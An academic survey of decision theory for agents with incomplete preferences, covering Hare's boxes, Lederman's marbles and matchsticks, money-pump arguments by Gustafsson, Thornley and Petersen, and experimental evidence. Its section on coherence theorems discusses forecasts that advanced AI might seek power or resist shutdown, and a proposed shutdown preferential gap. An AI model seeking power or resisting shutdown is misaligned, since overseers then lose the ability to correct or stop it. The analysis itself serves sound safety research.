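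Hare develops this idea into a theory called prospectism, which permits an act only if it maximises expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. It rules out the right box, because on every weighting of the two functions the left box is worth 7 and the right box 6. Independence also implies that the left box is better, since replacing A with A+ improves an even gamble between A and B, and then replacing B with B+ improves it again. Anyone who permits the right box must therefore reject independence, and so can't rely on the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, which assumes it.

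Lederman agrees that she must take the left box, and gives one of Hare's arguments, which requires neither independence nor expected utilities. If the contents of the left box were swapped, so that it held B+ on heads and A+ on tails, it would be better than the right box however the coin landed. Since the coin is fair, the swap should make no difference to her. Ralf Bader defends the same conclusion using the principle of stochastic dominance, roughly that one should prefer a gamble if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of outcome.

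Miriam Schoenfield thinks the agent may take either box, as do Bales, Cohen and Handfield in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. The agent already knows that if she looked inside, she would have no preference, whatever she saw. They therefore think that not knowing the contents doesn't oblige her to take the left box. Bales and colleagues propose a principle called Competitiveness, on which an act is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, the agent does not prefer any alternative's outcome to that of the act.

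They answer the argument about the bonus with another pair of boxes. A charity tosses a coin. On heads, it puts a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the left box and a voucher for a suit shop in the right, then adds a suit to each. On tails, it swaps the vouchers and adds no suits. Either way, it adds a dollar to the right box. The recipient cannot rank the vouchers, but would much rather have the casual voucher with a suit than anything else. Only the left box can contain that combination, so she should take the left box. Yet both boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar. Counting a dollar as a separate reason can therefore give the wrong answer. This undermines Hare's first argument, but not the arguments from independence or from swapping the contents.

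Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism is too sensitive to the odds. Suppose a die, not a coin, fills the boxes, so that the left box holds A+ with a probability of one sixth and B+ otherwise, while the right box holds the other career. Prospectism then permits either box, whereas with a single box one should still obviously take the bonus. They think the theory requires choosing the left box only if the odds are exactly even.

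That depends on which completions count. The left box remains better on both of the graduate's functions for any probability of A+ between 7/16 and 9/16. At a probability of one sixth, the left box would most likely give her music and the right box law, so her lack of preference between the careers unsurprisingly carries over to the boxes.

Hare also worked out a theory, deferentialism, on which she may take either box, but he does not favour it. It lets her use a different utility function for each state of the world. If she uses the second function for heads and the first for tails, the right box is worth 10 either way and the left box only 3. Lederman shows that the theory gives the wrong answer in much simpler cases. It permits someone who likes both marbles and matchsticks to turn down a coin toss in which she wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. She can do so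 by using a function on which matchsticks are worth very little for heads and one on which they are worth a great deal for tails.

Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, derive a similar conflict from preferences about postponing decisions. In their model, an agent prefers one option to another if the difference in utility exceeds a second number, which measures how vague the comparison is. Under their main axiom, someone who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B would rather leave open the choice between A+ and B+ than the choice between A and B. Under a second axiom, she prefers to postpone exactly those choices that she cannot make. If she has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A, she then has none between the two open choices, which contradicts the main axiom. The two axioms together therefore rule out the graduate's preferences over all four options.

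### Marbles and matchsticks

She prefers a coin toss between law and music to the office job, though she prefers neither career to that job. This is an instance of the puzzle at the centre of Lederman's paper. His agent, Mira, collects marbles and matchsticks. She would not prefer to give up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she is not indifferent to these trades either. She values each extra marble as much as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither seeks nor avoids risk. In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of the two trades she makes. The puzzle is whether she should prefer to play. On average she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept, but she prefers neither possible result to what she has now.

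Three principles, each of which seems plausible, lead to a contradiction.

- Negative Dominance: if someone cares about gambles only for their prizes and prefers one gamble to another, she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.
- Unidimensional Expectations: if only one of the two goods is at stake, Mira is indifferent between a gamble and its average result.
- Independence, as before.

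Lederman writes each result as a pair, with matchsticks first and marbles second, so that her present collection is (0, 0).

1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for four marbles.
2. By independence, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and a four-sided die that yields (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Improve two of these results by adding four marbles to the second and four matchsticks to the last. The die now yields (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4), and she prefers it to (0, 0).
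4. Two of the new results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The other two differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). By independence, she is indifferent between the improved die and an even chance of these averages, which is the Hard Game.
5. So she prefers the Hard Game to (0, 0), although she prefers neither of its prizes. This contradicts Negative Dominance.

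Swapping heads and tails does not show that Mira must play the Hard Game, because neither result of the game is preferable to keeping what she has. Someone can therefore hold that one must take the left box in Hare's puzzle and that Mira may refuse the game.

Those who accept Competitiveness must allow her to refuse, but Lederman raises another problem for them. In one game, Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first game has an average payoff of zero and the second an average gain of one marble, so by Unidimensional Expectations she prefers the second. But she has no preference between losing four matchsticks and losing two marbles, or between winning four matchsticks and winning four marbles, so by Competitiveness she may choose the first. Each game involves only one good, and valuing such games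 at their average is more or less what it means to be neutral about risk. This conflict is stronger evidence against Competitiveness than the verdict on Hare's boxes, about which intuitions differ.

If we represent Mira by a set of utility functions, we accept independence, and so she must prefer the Hard Game. Lederman asks why she must, if she cares only about prizes. One explanation uses Broome's view that hard cases are vague. If one of the options is always better and it is only unsettled which one, the game might be definitely better than her present collection even though neither prize definitely is. This explanation will not satisfy anyone who thinks the options are really incomparable.

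The alternative is to give up independence. Lederman proposes that Mira value a gamble at its average only if she can rank all its possible prizes. She then accepts an even chance of gaining four of each good or losing two of each, but need not accept the Hard Game. This theory is consistent with Negative Dominance and with stochastic dominance, so she would still take the left box. Lederman does not fully endorse this theory either, because it does not explain why independence should fail exactly when the prizes are hard to compare.

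*Hard Choices Made Harder*, by Ryan Doody, gives a related impossibility result, that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints. According to Lederman, Doody argues that defenders of incomplete preferences must reject the principle that one may refuse a gamble that is never better than the alternative and probably worse. Lederman adds a case in which Mira can have either one more of each good for certain or a gamble with a 52 percent chance of nothing and a 24 percent chance each of (9, −3) and (−3, 9). Assume that she does not prefer either of those prizes to the certain gain. The gamble is then worse more than half the time and never better, yet it averages 1.44 of each good, so on every weighting of the goods she should take it.

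Agents with complete preferences face none of these conflicts, and Lederman accepts this as some evidence, though not strong evidence, for requiring completeness. If neither of two lives is better for Mira and she knows it, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference between them. Comparisons between gambles over those lives may be messier than comparisons between the lives themselves.

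### The precision fallacy

Even if the graduate ought to have complete preferences, it would not follow that any particular completion is the right one. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, applies this point to welfare economics, which tries to measure how well off people are by their own standards. Economists in this field often find that people's choices are inconsistent. Many respond by assuming that each person would have a stable and complete set of preferences if she were rational, and they treat departures from it as mistakes. Thoma uses the critics' name for this approach, preference purification, and grants for the sake of argument that rationality requires complete preferences, a claim that rests largely on arguments about exploitation.

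An economist wants to know whether a policy that moves the graduate from the orchestra to the better-paid legal job would make her better off. If she gave the first function a weight of 0.6, she would be better off, and at 0.4 she would be worse off. Either weight would make her preferences complete, and nothing in her present attitudes favours one over the other. An economist who reports a definite gain or loss has therefore chosen a weight on her behalf. The fallacy is to infer that her welfare already has a precise measure from the fact that she ought to have precise preferences. On every weighting, however, she is better off as a lawyer with the raise than as a lawyer without it.

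The same problem arises with risk. Thoma uses a version of Maurice Allais's example in which many people prefer 250 million euros for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of the same sum, a 10 percent chance of 1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of 1.25 billion to an 11 percent chance of 250 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, but a person who has both preferences could correct it by becoming either more or less cautious. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which correction would be truer to the person.

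Economists who do not notice that they are making a choice may let their own values decide it. Thoma finds signs of this in methods that correct risky choices towards risk neutrality, and in work on nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented. That work tends to assume that people really prefer the healthier food. Failing to notice the choice can also lead to needless interference. If someone hunting for a flat keeps switching between a small one near work and a large one near the countryside, and loses nothing by switching, there may be no mistake to correct.

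Thoma sees two ways to avoid the fallacy. Economists could openly use a standard of welfare that does not depend only on people's own attitudes and is subject to democratic control. Or they could leave welfare partly indeterminate, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's 2009 framework does. It sets aside choices that reflect clear errors, such as false beliefs, and ranks one option above another for a person only where her remaining choices agree across contexts. Bernheim and colleagues have used it to evaluate default contributions to pension plans, so partial rankings can still guide policy.

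Asking the graduate to make up her mind would not always remove the indeterminacy. If she came to care more about prosperity than music, her interests would have changed and the economist could measure them. But she might just settle on a weight of 0.6 to make her choices consistent, while her desires stay as unsettled as before. Thoma thinks her welfare could then remain indeterminate even though her preferences are complete.

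## Whether incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation

The main argument for requiring complete preferences is that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose money through a series of trades she has no objection to. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. In the earliest example, which Gustafsson retells from a 1955 paper, a professor prefers contract C to A, B to C, and A to B. A dean can therefore charge the professor 20 dollars for each of three changes that end with the original contract. The graduate's preferences, unlike the professor's, don't run in a circle, so a money pump that works on her has to include pairs of options she cannot rank.

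### Swaps she may make and swaps she must make

Let A be the graduate's current legal job, B a place in an orchestra, and A− the same legal job at 100 dollars a year less. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either legal job. She faces at most two decisions.

1. She can keep A, which ends the matter, or swap it for B.
2. If she has taken B, she can keep it or swap it for A−.

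Maximality permits both swaps, because she never prefers what she gives up to what she receives. She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by doing nothing. Gustafsson assumes that she knows about both offers from the start, because losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational.

However, nothing forces her to make either swap. She could refuse the first, or accept it and stay in the orchestra, in which case the exploiter has only given her B for A. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and concedes it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. In a forcing pump, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step.

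### Gustafsson's forcing pump

To build a forcing pump, Gustafsson first asks which of the two swaps was the mistake. Making both swaps was irrational, because she paid for something she could have kept for free. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the swaps must have been irrational, since it is hard to see where else the irrationality could come from. The second swap was not irrational, because A was no longer available by then and she did not prefer B to A−. So the first swap is irrational if she goes on to make the second. But whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what she will do later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if she would have stayed in the orchestra afterwards.

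The resulting principle of precaution requires the agent to keep A if giving it up leads to a choice between A− and something she does not prefer to A−. In his 2016 paper, Gustafsson allowed the first swap as long as she stopped there. He later rejected this view because it lets future events determine whether an earlier choice was rational.

Precaution protects her from the two swaps but exposes her to a longer series of swaps. Let A−− be the legal job at 200 dollars less, and B− the orchestra at 100 dollars less. She starts with A and knows she will receive up to four offers.

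| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She ends with A− | She receives the second offer |
| Second | She ends with A−− | She receives the third offer |
| Third | She ends with B | She receives the fourth offer |
| Fourth | She ends with B− | She keeps A |

She works backwards from the last offer, predicting what she would do at each point.

- At the fourth offer, she has no preference between A and B−, so she might choose either.
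- At the third, accepting gives her B. Refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to B. Precaution requires her to accept.
- At the second, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B, and might take either.
- At the first, accepting gives her A−. Refusing might leave her with A−−, which is worse, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to A−. Precaution again requires her to accept.

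So she gives up 100 dollars a year and ends up with the job she already had. If her gap is wide enough, an exploiter can add earlier rounds and take a large sum.

Gustafsson sets out everything the argument needs.

| Assumption | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Backward induction | She takes her predicted later choices into account, at least at points she can reach without choosing irrationally |
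| Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay for what one could knowingly have kept for free |
| Irrationality of single sourings | It is irrational to pass up A and then take A−, even if refusing every offer would have given her B |
| Rational decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order |
| Decision-tree separability | Only the options she can still reach affect what she may choose |
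| Future-choice independence | What she will in fact do later does not affect whether a choice is rational now |
| Weak insensitivity to souring | A gap survives some worsening of at least one of the two options |
| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | A gap that survives some worsening of one option also survives some worsening of the other |
| Preferential invulnerability | Preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all situations |
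| Possibility | Someone could make her these four offers |

Most of the replies reject decision-tree separability. They let the graduate take account of what she has already turned down.

### Refusing to settle for less

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, suggests that agents with gaps in their preferences should never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. If the graduate has given up A for B, she must then refuse A−. Thornley states a fuller version, the Caprice Rule, in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by Wentworth and Lorell (2023). Under this rule, she avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence would do at least as well on all her utility functions and better on one. She chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

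The rule also protects her from exploitation by the four offers. If she reaches the fourth, she has already refused B, so she cannot take B−, and she keeps A. If she reaches the second, she has refused A−, so she cannot take A−−. And she must refuse the first offer, because she can get A by refusing them all.

The policy never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she reasons backwards. A conflict would arise if, for example, she turned down A and then had to choose between X, which is worse than A, and Y, which is worse than X, because the policy would rule out both. But she would have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept it.

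Gustafsson objects that once A is gone, it should not matter to the graduate that she could have had it. He makes the same objection to resolute choice, the idea that an agent should carry out a plan she has adopted even if she would not otherwise choose what it requires. He argues that if the graduate carries out a plan although she now prefers to abandon it, she acts irrationally in doing so. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, then her original preferences look faulty. If it makes her unable to deviate, she has used an option that the original series of offers did not include. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but he thinks this is irrational once the reasons for a plan no longer apply.

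A more modest version avoids most of these objections. The graduate carries out her plan unless she comes to prefer something else. If she planned to stay in the orchestra, she can do so without acting against any preference, because she does not prefer A− to B. Gustafsson concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required her to follow this rule, but he denies that it does. Suppose she planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer. Her reason for not planning to take B− was that she could have B instead, and B is no longer available.

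This shows at most that she may abandon the plan, not that she will. If she reliably keeps to it, out of habit or temperament, nobody can exploit her this way. Gustafsson's conclusion about rationality could still be right, but none of his assumptions concerns her beliefs about what she will do. Oddly, then, precaution rules out swapping A for B even when she is certain that she will keep B. He admits that this may seem puzzling, and it is the hardest part of the argument to accept, because a swap that she knows will end with B leaves her no worse off by her own preferences.

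J. R. G. Williams, writing about indeterminacy, defends a stronger kind of commitment, in which a rational agent settles an indeterminate matter arbitrarily and that choice constrains her later ones. Suppose the graduate picks the clarinet and treats this as settling that the first of her two utility functions has a weight below 1/2, which makes the clarinet worth more. She must then refuse both A− and A. Thornley's policy would let her return to A, since she would be no worse off than when she started. Williams's approach therefore protects her too, but each arbitrary choice removes some of her indecision.

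### Petersen's theorem

Thornley's argument covers an agent who knows exactly which offers are coming. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result for a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the acceptable plans among those still available, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point, and may follow any that remain. Because the remaining plans are all acceptable, the rule never requires her to act against her preferences. Petersen assumes only Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity.

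Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force from losses that they only permit. When there is no uncertainty, even a shortsighted agent with consistent preferences is never forced into a loss. This holds for Gustafsson's four offers, where a shortsighted graduate would refuse the first offer because she prefers A to A−. She pays only if she looks ahead and takes precautions.

Permitted losses are harder to avoid, and the result depends on how the agent plans.

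| Kind of agent | When Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents permitted losses |
|---|---|
| Naive: picks an acceptable plan at each point without asking whether she will keep to it | Under certainty, and under uncertainty if the chances of events do not depend on what she plans to do afterwards |
| Sophisticated: predicts her own later choices | Under certainty and uncertainty, without that restriction |
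| Resolute: adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it | Under certainty and uncertainty, since she never carries out a plan that was worse from the start |

A sophisticated agent has trouble when she cannot predict how she will choose between options she does not rank. Petersen has her consider each possible later choice separately and compare the resulting plans, but shows that she can still end up with a dominated outcome, one that is worse than another she could have had, unless her rule also excludes plans that were worse earlier.

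The theorem shows that a gap in an agent's preferences need not make the agent worse off, even under uncertainty, if it follows a suitable rule. This does not refute Gustafsson's argument, because the rule depends on options that are no longer available and so violates separability.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. They expect advanced systems to avoid such strategies and therefore to be maximisers, which might seek power or resist being shut down.

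Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The theorems that people cite establish other things.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | It does not mention dominated strategies |
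| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar representations follow from other sets of axioms | They do not mention dominated strategies either |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief violate certain rules will accept sets of bets that are sure to lose | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

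Gustafsson's book argues that violating the axioms leaves an agent open to exploitation, but his arguments depend on contestable premises such as separability. The arguments also build on one another. His money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, his money pump for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If the money pump for completeness fails, the other arguments no longer apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

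Some critics accept that there is no theorem but think this changes little. They point out that an agent with one small gap in its preferences hardly differs from a maximiser. Thornley replies that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. Others argue that for any capable agent with gaps, someone could build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, and that it would often be simpler. That may well be true, and it would matter for forecasting which systems people will build, but it does not show that the agent with gaps loses anything.

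The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument from exploitation in 2023 and concluded that it fails, but in a way that is instructive for anyone modeling advanced AI. One problem is that exploitation can be possible without being likely. Under Gustafsson's principle of preferential invulnerability, an agent's preferences count as irrational in every situation if they would force a loss in a single far-fetched one. A developer has much less reason to remove a weakness that nobody will ever be in a position to exploit.

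### Whether memory completes the preferences

Thornley's policy protects the graduate only because she remembers what she has refused, and those refusals might gradually fill the gaps in her preferences. Suppose she turns down a legal job with a raise, A+, to join the orchestra, B. A year later, a firm unexpectedly offers her the legal job without the raise, A. She has no preference between A and B, but A is worse than A+, so the policy requires her to stay in the orchestra. Her preferences alone would let her take A, but her earlier refusal rules it out. This narrowing of her permissible options is called trammelling. If it went far enough, she would behave exactly like someone with complete preferences.

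Thornley accepts that an agent following the Caprice Rule may move towards complete preferences in this way. Its preferences would become complete only after it had chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen argues that trammelling is limited, and that it does not happen at all if the agent knows which choices may arise and how likely they are. Such an agent chooses a plan at the outset that covers every contingency. Once it starts carrying out its plan, an observer may be able to predict the rest, but other plans were equally permissible when the agent chose. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but we cannot conclude that it preferred hay to water.

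Unforeseen choices can cause trammelling if they bring new options, as the firm's offer did, but not if they only open new routes to options the agent already knew about. Petersen proves a limit on this trammelling for agents that can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. However many choices such an agent has faced, it can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, someone who can compare any two legal jobs or any two orchestral jobs, but never a legal job with an orchestral one, can always choose freely between the best of each.

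The graduate's options do not fall into such classes. She would prefer law at a salary of 150,000 dollars to the orchestra, and she can compare any two legal salaries. If comparability were transitive, as the proof assumes, she could also compare the orchestra with law at 90,000 dollars, which she cannot. Another of Petersen's results does apply to her. She remains free to choose among options that she cannot compare with one another, as long as she prefers no other option to any of them. But this protects her freedom only among the very best jobs. Most hard cases resemble hers, since a large enough improvement to one option usually makes it preferable to the other.

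Another objection, from John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, is that an agent that selects one plan at the start and keeps to it seems to have done all its trammelling at once. Petersen replies that the agent's preferences have not changed, since it might select a different plan if it faced the same choices again. The sweetening test would also still reveal the gap, since the graduate might choose A+ even if B improved slightly.

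Both can be right. If no mixture of other plans beats a plan on both of her utility functions, that plan is best on some weighting of them, as with Levi's rule. Someone who watches her carry it out once can therefore describe her as having complete preferences, and would need to see further choices to tell otherwise. Wentworth cares about the single run because of a proposal to give AI systems a preferential gap about when they are shut down, and the system's actual behavior is what matters there.

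### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would have reason to fill them deliberately. They treat the agent as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences and a veto. In their example, they assign themselves these utilities for a shared pizza.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
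| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either, so anchovy plays the same role as the clarinet in the sweetening test. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

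Before the offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. They would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The contract might be unfair if one kind of offer came up more often than the other, so they let chance decide whether each concession takes effect. Suppose that, over 100 evenings, John's concession would turn 10 mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's would turn 20 anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If John's always takes effect and David's has a one-half chance of doing so, they can expect as many anchovy pizzas as before and 10 more pepperoni pizzas in place of mushroom. Each of them gains 10 units of utility.

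Wentworth and Lorell claim that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either, it can shift probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the probability of the third. They therefore expect such an agent to commit or modify itself until a utility function can represent its preferences. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, that a market of traders could have incomplete preferences without wasting anything, but his model left out contracts.

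The argument has several acknowledged weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. They must also agree about which offers are likely. If they could trade one topping for another, the value of a mushroom pizza might depend on what they could still exchange it for and how much time was left.

Thornley objects that the loss comes from the shortsighted use of vetoes, not from the gap in the pair's preferences. If the pair knew that accepting anchovy would let them trade up to pepperoni, the Caprice Rule would already forbid them to settle for mushroom. If they did not know, missing out on pepperoni would give them no reason to change their preferences.

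Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley then treats the uncertain offer as part of a gamble. Suppose the graduate has A and can swap it for B. If she swaps, there is an even chance that she will later be offered A+ in exchange for B, and she would accept that offer with probability p. Swapping therefore gives her A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If she prefers the gamble to A, or A to the gamble, she chooses the one she prefers. If she has no preference between them, she may choose either without pursuing a dominated strategy.

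The remaining case is a farsighted designer who builds a shortsighted agent, or a training process that has the same effect. A commitment can sometimes help here. There might be two equally likely situations, one in which choosing A means missing A+ and another in which choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. The designer can lower that chance only if one situation is more likely than the other. Even then, a commitment to B also makes B more frequent and A less so, which the agent does not regard as an improvement.

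The argument is most convincing for real groups. John and David each have complete preferences, so both can tell that they gain from the contract. But the graduate is one person who cannot rank two careers, and as Petersen points out, a single agent with incomplete preferences need not be a committee.

### Transitivity and ambiguity

The graduate might still lose money through some other feature of her preferences. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to a third job, C, but is indifferent between A and C. These preferences are not transitive, and Gustafsson derives a cycle from them. She prefers A to B by some margin, so she also prefers A−, a slightly worse version of A, to B. Because she is indifferent between A and C, she prefers C to A−. She therefore prefers B to C, C to A− and A− to B, which leaves her open to a version of the dean's scheme.

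If she has a gap between A and C instead, the argument fails, because she need not prefer C to A−. It doesn't fail in this way when her preferences are indeterminate, which helps to explain why Gustafsson treated indeterminate preferences differently from gaps in 2016. Each sharpening is complete, so any that violates transitivity produces a circle, even though it is unsettled which sharpening describes her. Someone who follows Broome in treating hard cases as vague can therefore still use the pump for transitivity, but someone who believes in real gaps can use it only if the pump for completeness works.

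*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) considers agents whose preferences are complete and transitive but who care how clear their evidence is. Suppose half the balls in one urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion of red balls in a second urn. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on a draw from the first urn than on a draw from the second, whether the bet is for or against red.

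Suppose the agent learns whether the two draws match, meaning that both are red or neither is. If they match, the bets on red from the two urns pay in the same cases, so she is indifferent between them. If they do not match, she may like the bet on red from the second urn at least as much as the one from the first. In that case, her original preference for betting on red from the first urn disappears or reverses whatever she learns. If she still prefers the bet on red from the first urn when the draws do not match, then her preference between the bets against red disappears or reverses whatever she learns, because when the draws do not match, each bet against red pays exactly when the bet on red from the other urn does.

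Let X be the bet that she prefers now, and Y the bet that she will like at least as much as X whatever she learns. An exploiter gives her X−, a slightly worse version of X that she still prefers to Y. She can pay a small fee to keep X− without learning anything. If she doesn't pay, she learns whether the draws match and may then swap X− for Y. She foresees that she would swap, because Y would then seem better than X−. She now prefers X− minus the fee to Y, so she pays, although she could have kept X− for free by refusing every offer.

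Elga and Gustafsson assume that once an agent learns an outcome can't happen, it no longer affects her preferences, and that she would always accept some small cost to get the option she prefers. They show that naive and shortsighted agents also lose money, in a slightly different series of offers. They conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is, but acknowledge that many objections to this condition remain.

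Their result does not apply to the graduate while her preferences are incomplete, but it could if she completed them. Under the cautious rule of Gilboa and colleagues, she would rank options by their lowest expected utility, which typically makes an agent ambiguity-averse. To avoid paying the fee, she would then have to refuse Y when she strictly preferred it. Now she can avoid paying by turning down A− to stay in the orchestra, which goes against none of her preferences.

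## Laboratory evidence on whether people's preferences are complete

The graduate is an invented example, and advice on how she should choose would be of little use if nobody had preferences like hers. Ordinary choice experiments cannot show whether anyone does, because participants must take one of the options and so appear to prefer it. A participant who takes the first of two gambles may prefer it, be indifferent, have misread the question, or be unable to rank the two.

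Economists who look for gaps in people's preferences therefore let participants do something other than choose. Three kinds of response can reveal a gap, though each also has other explanations.

| Response | Why simple indifference does not explain it | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to postpone the choice | She could take either option now and save the fee | She expects to learn something by waiting |
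| Leaving the choice to chance over a range of offers | She can be indifferent at only one offer in the range | She likes the mixture for its own sake, or answers erratically |
| Saying she does not know, when "exactly the same" is another possible answer | She could have said that the options were the same | She has a preference but has not worked out what it is |

### Paying to postpone

In *Are preferences complete*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) offered people choices between gambles and sure sums of money, and let them pay a small fee to postpone the choice until a later session. Some paid, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". They also found that people were still risk-averse when the analysis allowed for incomplete preferences.

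Indifference alone would not explain paying a fee to postpone the choice, but uncertainty about one's future tastes could. Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to feel bold or timid next week, and that the gamble would be worth 10 dollars to her if she feels bold and 6 if she feels timid. Today she values it at 8 dollars, the same as the sure sum on offer. If she waits, she can take the gamble when she feels bold and the 8 dollars when she feels timid, which is worth 9 dollars on average. She should therefore pay up to a dollar to postpone, even though her preferences are complete. Treating postponement as a sign of incomplete preferences requires assuming that people want flexibility because they cannot rank the options.

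In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods, including headsets. Some participants had to choose, while others could defer at a small cost. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35 percent of participants used the option to defer. Those who could defer generally made more consistent choices than those who had to choose. Their behaviour also fit utility maximisation less well than it fit a model in which people choose an option only if they prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer.

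The gain in consistency is useful evidence because it would not appear if people deferred at random. It might appear if they had complete preferences and deferred when two headsets were almost equally good, since mistakes are most common then, but they would have had little reason to pay in those cases.

### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva tested 165 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, and analysed the answers of the 148 who never chose an obviously worse option. In one task, students compared a sure sum with a gamble that had an even chance of paying 20 dollars or nothing. The sure sum rose from 0 to 20 dollars over 19 rows, and in each row students could take either option or set the chance of receiving each, in steps of 10 percent. Agranov and Ortoleva picked one question at random to determine each student's payment.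 If that question was a list like this one, they carried out the student's answer in only one row.

Here is how a student with a gap might answer some of the rows.

| Sure sum | Chance she gives the sure sum |
|---|---|
| $4 | 0% |
| $7 | 30% |
| $8 | 40% |
| $9 | 50% |
| $11 | 80% |
| $13 | 100% |

She clearly prefers the gamble to 4 dollars, and 13 dollars to the gamble. If she were indifferent between the gamble and 8 dollars, she would strictly prefer 9 dollars to the gamble, by the same reasoning as in the sweetening test, and would choose the 9 dollars outright rather than randomise. Under expected utility theory, a mixture is never better than its better component. If 9 dollars has a utility of 9 and the gamble a utility of 8, an even mixture has a utility of only 8.5. So if her preferences are complete and satisfy the theory, she can have a reason to randomise in at most one row.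 If she randomises in more, one explanation is that her preferences have a gap from 7 to 11 dollars, perhaps because she has one utility function on which the gamble is worth 6 dollars and another on which it is worth 12.

In this task, 72 percent of the students randomised in more than one row, and their range ran on average from 5.30 to 11.90 dollars. When Agranov and Ortoleva counted only mixtures that gave each option at least a 40 percent chance, more than half of the students still randomised in more than one row. Across three such tasks, 79 percent had a range in at least one and 55 percent had a range in all three.

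The students do not seem to have answered carelessly, since their answers moved steadily from one option to the other as the sums rose. They also filled in ordinary lists, where they had to take one option in each row. Of the 51 who switched back and forth at least once in those lists, 45 also randomised over a range when they could. Researchers usually treat such switching as a mistake. When students had to choose, they tended to be cautious, switching to the sure sum near the bottom of the range in which they mixed the options most evenly. This fits the idea that people complete their preferences by taking the safe option when in doubt, as Gilboa and colleagues' axiom of Caution requires.

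Randomising is less direct evidence of a gap than it looks in the example. The student's answers conflict with the combination of completeness and independence, so her preferences might be complete but violate independence, because she values a mixture more than either of its parts. A gap by itself also wouldn't give her a reason to randomise. The mixture falls between the gamble and the sum on each of her two utility functions, so she does not prefer it to either. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people randomise to avoid a difficult decision, and some students did report wanting the computer to decide for them.

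Adeney designed an experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* to separate the explanations for mixing. Most of it reflected stochastic choice, the tendency to choose differently when facing the same options again. Incomplete preferences and a taste for mixtures each explained only a small share. If that holds generally, the wide ranges among the Irvine students make their preferences look more incomplete than they are.

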